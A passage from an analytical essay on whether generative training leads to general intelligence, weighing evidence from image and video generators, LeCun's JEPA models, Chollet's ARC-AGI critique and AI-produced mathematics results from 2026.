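3. A large enough model with such concepts can reason and act flexibly in unfamiliar situations.
4. Generative training on a large enough scale therefore leads to general intelligence.

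There is good evidence that generators form concepts of objects, and reasonable evidence that they form concepts of parts. Switching off a few units in a GAN removed trees from pictures of churches, and a probe trained on 30 photographs could find horses' legs in new ones. Results from Hümmer and colleagues suggest that a generator's groupings are also useful for finding objects and parts in general. They trained a segmentation network on masks from Stable Diffusion, then on 100 labelled pictures from SAM's training data. It reached 93.5% of the performance of a network trained on 100,000 labelled examples from the same data.

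The phrase "from data alone" is less accurate, because people chose the pictures, designed the networks and wrote the captions, and a text model's data consist of human concepts already put into words. This hardly matters for the rest of the argument, since a route to general intelligence could include some human help. It is harder to establish whether models can form concepts of cause, number and purpose in the same way, and whether having such concepts is enough for general intelligence.

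### What good prediction requires

Sutskever gave the best-known argument that prediction leads to broad understanding. He told Patel that to predict the next token well, a model has to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People's thoughts, feelings and circumstances shape what they write, so a model that predicts their writing well enough must capture something about these. Such a model might even surpass the people it learned from, because if asked what a person with much greater insight would do, it might extrapolate from the people in its training data. Miessler's *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model* quotes a talk from the same year in which Sutskever said that the network learns a "compressed, abstract, usable representation".

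This argument extends to text the idea in OpenAI's 2016 essay that reproducing pictures forces a network to discover their structure. The argument's weak point is the phrase "well enough". Suppose knowing how a lame horse shifts its weight matters for one token in 10,000, and raises the probability of the right token there from 0.05 to 0.5. The model's average penalty per token then falls by 0.00023. A habit of style that matters for every tenth token, and raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.55, lowers the average penalty by 0.0095, about 41 times as much. The model will usually learn the habit of style first. A bigger model with more data may later learn how a lame horse moves, which is a good reason to expect scale to help, but a model can have an excellent average score without knowing anything about lameness.

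Cause is a harder case, because even perfect prediction may not be enough to learn it. Suppose a collection contains 100 photographs of horses:

| | Lame | Not lame |
|---|---|---|
| Bandaged leg | 40 | 10 |
| No bandage | 10 | 40 |

Someone who knew nothing about horses might conclude that people bandage lame horses, or that bandages make horses lame. Both explanations fit the photographs equally well, but they imply different results if someone took off all the bandages. The share of lame horses would fall from 50% to 20% if bandages caused lameness, but stay at 50% if lameness led to bandages. A generator could draw all four kinds of horse in the right proportions without representing which explanation is true, just as it could draw every horse from rotated factors.

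Real training data are richer than this. Videos show people removing bandages, and books explain why vets put them on. A model can learn about causes from such data, so whether it does depends on what the data contain as well as how much there is. The type of data also matters for number and purpose. Image generators have trouble drawing 35 separate objects, but a language model can write a program that draws them. In Gary Marcus's tandem bicycle example, ChatGPT put a derailleur inside the wheel, although written descriptions explain what a derailleur is for. Text seems to be the better source for both concepts, but it is unclear how far models that learn from it connect words with the things they refer to.

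Sutskever has never said that prediction alone is enough for general intelligence, and in 2023 he thought it quite likely that AGI would take a somewhat different form and combine several older ideas. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them with a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and probably has the better career, because what they learned carries over to other work. Sutskever later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

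### Video models on tasks nobody trained them for

If generative training produces general abilities, a generator should be able to do useful things besides generating. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested this with Google's Veo 3. They gave it a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, such as to slide a red circle through a maze without crossing the walls, and it generated an eight-second video. They made 18,384 videos, covering 62 tasks in an informal survey and seven in measured tests, with no extra training for any task.

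| Task | Veo 3, best of ten tries | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining edges (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialised system |
| Separating objects (IoU) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Google's image generator Nano Banana |
| Lining up the right number of animals | Up to 93% | About chance for Veo 2 |
| Solving 5 × 5 mazes | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

Veo 3 came out about half a year after Veo 2, so the improvement was fast. The figures are weaker evidence of reliability. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model that solved them on 14% of its tries would solve 78% of them within ten tries. The pictures used to test object separation were also easy, with one to three large objects.

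Some of Veo 3's ability may come from a language model, which Google's service uses to rewrite prompts before passing them to the video model. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the pictures alone, so Veo 3 probably contributed there. Veo 3 could also complete visual analogies that involved a change of colour or size, but it did worse than guessing on reflections and rotations, which suggests a systematic error about spatial relations.

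Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) got stronger results in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* by giving Nano Banana Pro a little extra training on its original data mixed with a small proportion of vision tasks. The resulting model, Vision Banana, answers questions about a picture by generating a new one. For example, if a prompt assigns orange to "cat ears", the model colours the ears orange, and a simple program can convert the colours into a mask.

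Vision Banana scored a mean IoU of 69.9 out of 100 on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, while SAM 3, a leading segmentation network, scored 65.2. Neither had trained on Cityscapes, and a specialised network trained on it scored 84.2. Vision Banana also slightly outperformed specialised networks at estimating distances and which way surfaces face. It remained about as good at making pictures as the original model, and people preferred its pictures in 53.5% of comparisons.

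These skills cannot be called untaught, because the generator received extra training. Other AI models had labelled the pictures used for segmentation, which brought in some human ideas about objects, and even a small share of a huge collection can be a lot of examples. Still, the same generator handled outlines, distances and surfaces after light training, and none of the extra examples came from the collections used for testing. Gabeur and colleagues reasonably conclude that the generator already had most of what these tasks require. This is good evidence that generative training produces general vision, which is a large part, but not all, of what people can do.

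### Physics beyond the training examples

A general intelligence also has to cope with situations unlike those it learned from. A video model might be trained only on falls of up to one second, in which a ball drops 4.9*t*² metres in *t* seconds. The model could learn this law, or it could learn another way of continuing falls that works equally well in that range. After two seconds, the law puts the ball 19.6 metres down, while a model that kept the ball moving at the speed it had after one second would put it at 14.7 metres. Both models would produce realistic short falls, so a test of whether a model has learned a physical law has to go outside the range of its training videos.

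He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VGI-Bench*, did something broader by measuring how far a video model's new skills extend beyond its training tasks. Other researchers had trained three open video models on a million artificial, diagram-like examples of visual reasoning. He and colleagues tested the models before and after this training on realistic scenes, and sorted the test tasks by how closely their structure resembled the training tasks. The score, from 0 to 100, multiplies progress towards the goal by how well the video obeys the rules of the task:

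| Model | Similar tasks | Partly similar tasks | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 15.3 → 55.8 | 17.8 → 34.9 | 29.2 → 35.4 |
| Wan2.1 | 11.3 → 25.1 | 17.0 → 20.2 | 25.6 → 22.0 |
| LTX-2.3 | 15.0 → 24.1 | 18.2 → 23.6 | 15.5 → 19.2 |

The training helped most with tasks similar to its examples, and made one model worse at different tasks. Two models improved a little on different tasks, so they learned more than how to repeat the examples. But Wan2.2's score on skills that depend on the order of events fell from 37.0 to 25.8.

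Commercial models made physical mistakes too. In one video, a laptop tilted up while a cup lying on its lid stayed where it was. In another, a second car appeared partway through a maze. The best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 across all 27 tasks, and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. These scores don't show how often the models fail in general, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had solved and another had failed.

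Wiedemer and colleagues reasonably respond to failures like these that a test sets only a lower limit on what a model can do. In one of their tests, the best prompt wording beat the worst by 64 percentage points. But when He and colleagues tried prompts that spelled out the whole solution, the gains were limited. They also looked at pictures from partway through denoising in four open models. At every stage, a wrong solution turned into a right one in less than 1% of cases, while about a quarter of solutions changed from one wrong answer to another in the middle of the process. Image generators likewise settle an object's position early, which works well for composing a picture, but reasoning often requires revising early decisions.

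### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks machines should learn from watching the world but predicting pixels is the wrong way to do it. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left Meta to found AMI, which is developing an alternative and has raised a reported $1 billion.

LeCun also argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. A large language model learns from roughly 30 trillion tokens, or about 10¹⁴ bytes. He estimates that a child's two optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has also received about 10¹⁴ bytes. But the comparison counts raw data, and much of what a child sees in one second is almost the same as in the second before. It also supports learning from video,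 which generators such as Veo already do.

His argument against pixels applies directly to those generators. In 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, an edited Chinese version of a keynote he gave in September 2026, LeCun describes a camera filming the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether someone is about to walk in, which the current frame doesn't show. In a video of a horse, the blades of grass are similarly unpredictable. If 300 pixels show legs and 6,000 show grass, with the same average error per pixel, the grass contributes 20 times as much to the loss as the legs.

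LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder *E* turns the current frame *x* into a short list of numbers, and turns the later frame *y* into another. A predictor *P* then estimates the second list from the first and, in models for robots, from the action *a* taken in between:

loss = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

This loss doesn't require the encoder to represent each blade of grass, so the encoder can leave those details out and keep the position of the legs, which is easier to predict. A similar encoder might represent fur as a kind of surface without recording individual hairs.

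The encoder can minimize this loss by turning every frame into the same list, which makes the predictor always right but the representation useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) calls this failure representation collapse. One way to prevent it is to add a penalty called SIGReg, which projects the lists for many frames onto random directions and checks whether the values along each direction form a bell curve. Identical lists would form a single spike and get a large penalty.

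*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a model that plans actions. The model receives a picture of the goal, proposes several sequences of actions and predicts the representation each would lead to. It adjusts the actions to bring the predicted representations closer to the goal's, carries out the first few actions, observes the result and plans again. It succeeded 93.5% of the time across ten simulated tasks that involved moving around and handling objects, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel, an earlier JEPA. When the goal was 100 steps away, it succeeded 46.2% of the time on four of the tasks, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel.

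These results show fast progress, but they don't show that JEPAs plan better than video generators, because the systems Fu and colleagues compared with LeWAM don't predict pixels either. The clearest advantage of JEPAs is speed. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a model from Meta, took about 16 seconds to plan an action, while planning by generating pixels took about four minutes. LeWAM also uses a technique from generative AI to propose actions, turning random noise into a plan step by step, much as a diffusion model turns noise into a picture.

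Leaving out detail also has risks. Fu and colleagues note that JEPAs can favour distractions that stay the same over time, because these are very easy to predict, and can lose information that a robot needs. JEPAs are not clearly better at recognising things, either. *UniJEPA* (2026) reports linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet of 74.9% for its own model and 81.3% for DINOv2.

Pixel prediction has produced useful abstractions, which is the best reply to LeCun. A diffusion model can generate one plausible arrangement of grass without predicting which way each blade will bend. The model trained on horses separated body parts better than SwAV, which matches representations instead of restoring pixels. LeCun's case is stronger as a claim about efficiency. Korchinski and colleagues' mathematics supports that claim, since a learner in their artificial language needed far less data to find the higher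 levels when it predicted its own representations.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that world models are a new idea, and told Brodsky that AI has used them since the 1950s. He also said that relying on a single uniform model makes planning impossibly complicated. People use many models at different levels of abstraction, rather than planning a holiday as a series of 800 million muscle movements. Neither a concept of legs nor a good prediction of the next few movements supplies the higher levels.

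### Stored patterns and new combinations

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning test, could accept all the evidence that generative models have concepts and still reject the conclusion that they are a route to general intelligence. In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he divides intelligence into acquiring abstractions and recombining them on the spot to deal with something new. He grants that neural networks acquire abstractions fairly well, though they need far more data than people do. He thinks a standard network can't do the on-the-spot recombining at all, because its weights stay fixed after training and it can only retrieve and blend stored patterns.

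Chollet also separates two kinds of abstraction. One groups things by how similar they are, as when someone sorts beetles into types. The other finds an exact structure that different things share, as when a programmer notices that two programs contain the same procedure. A generator's concept of legs is mostly based on similarity, but a horse's arrangement of four legs, in two pairs, each joined to the trunk, is a matter of structure. If this distinction is right, a generator should draw good legs but sometimes get the number wrong, as older generators did.

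ARC-AGI tests for recombination. Each puzzle shows three or four pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Developers scaled up language models about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but scores from models without extra reasoning rose only from 0% to about 10%. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, reached 76% at about $200 a puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000. Chollet accepted this as the first sign of real fluid intelligence in an AI model, but objected to the cost. On a harder version released in March 2025, o3's score fell to the low double digits at a reasonable cost.

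Chollet wrote this in 2025, and parts of it are out of date. He described language models as helpless with anything that had no direct equivalent in their training data, which can't be reconciled with the mathematics they did in 2026. Even small diffusion models can draw a blue triangle after seeing only red ones, although he would probably call that blending. His point that o3 succeeded because it did something extra while solving the puzzle has held up better. It weakens the claim that concepts and scale are enough, but it doesn't count against generative training as a foundation.

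LeCun and Chollet both judge intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how many kinds it can learn. By that standard, a 17-year-old who learns to drive in about 20 hours is far ahead of systems that need vast amounts of recorded driving. Someone who cares only about what a finished system can do will give this difference less weight, because training happens once and millions of copies can share the result. The dispute therefore depends partly on how general intelligence is defined.

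### The mathematics of 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

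In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026), "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts". These results are strong evidence of flexible reasoning, at least in mathematics. LeCun grants that AI can do mathematics and write code, but regards skills that a system has trained for as different from intelligence. That distinction is hard to maintain for an open problem, because nobody could have trained a model on a solution that didn't exist.

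They are weaker evidence that generative training alone is enough, because the systems also use reinforcement learning, tools and often many agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. The model therefore has to succeed sometimes before it can improve. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and a model with little knowledge of mathematics chooses each one correctly 10% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts and have almost nothing to learn from. If generative training raises the 10% to 80%, it will succeed about once in 87 attempts, and reinforcement learning can then raise that rate.

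Many agents with a proof checker can find proofs that a single agent would probably miss. If 10,000 agents each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of finding a proof, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and the checker would identify the correct proof. Teams of agents aren't always necessary, though. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems to produce its October results, mostly with a single prompt for each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026).

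In this example, generative training makes the other methods workable, and those methods make an unreliable ability dependable enough to produce a proof. Researchers would have to get similar results from a model with no reinforcement learning to show that generative training is sufficient. To show that it is necessary, they would have to remove it and find that the rest of the system could not make up for it. The 2026 results don't establish either claim, although it is hard to imagine a system achieving those results without first learning a great deal from human mathematics.

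Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for AI. A computer can check a proof exactly, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time, whereas a robot that drops a plate may break it. The Navier–Stokes proof is a major step beyond what people knew, but people supplied the concepts, the equations and the question. Russell told Brodsky that people took tens of thousands of years to get from what they saw to the equations of electromagnetism, building concepts on earlier concepts, and that he had seen nothing like this in deep learning.

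### Whether general intelligence needs a concept of legs

Forming a concept such as legs is not sufficient for general intelligence. A GAN trained only on horses could pass every test for a concept of legs and still be unable to answer a question, plan a journey or learn to draw a chair. Its representation would be general across horses and useful for drawing them, but the rest of the network can only draw. Having many such concepts wouldn't necessarily make a model generally intelligent either, because it would also need to pick out the relevant ones, combine them, detect errors and select actions.

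A general intelligence needs some way of dealing with legs, because it has to handle tasks such as practicing veterinary medicine and teaching a robot to walk, but it need not divide the world as people do. Suppressing "horses" in one image generator took up to 64 features at once, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues' denoiser grouped dogs by pose instead of breed. A robot in a stable might do well with a broader category of things that hold up weight and may suddenly move, which would include a horse's legs and a person on a ladder but not the legs of a dead animal. People also acquire the concept in different ways. LeCun mentions that blind children learn through touch much of what others learn by sight.

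Researchers could test how much a human-like concept matters by finding the features for legs in a model that handles both text and pictures, then suppressing them. The model should get worse at drawing horses. If it could still explain why a horse is limping, or plan how a robot should step over a gate, it would have another way of reasoning about legs. If all these abilities failed together while the model remained as good at mathematics as before, that would be good evidence that it relies on one shared concept of legs, though another intelligent system might not need one.
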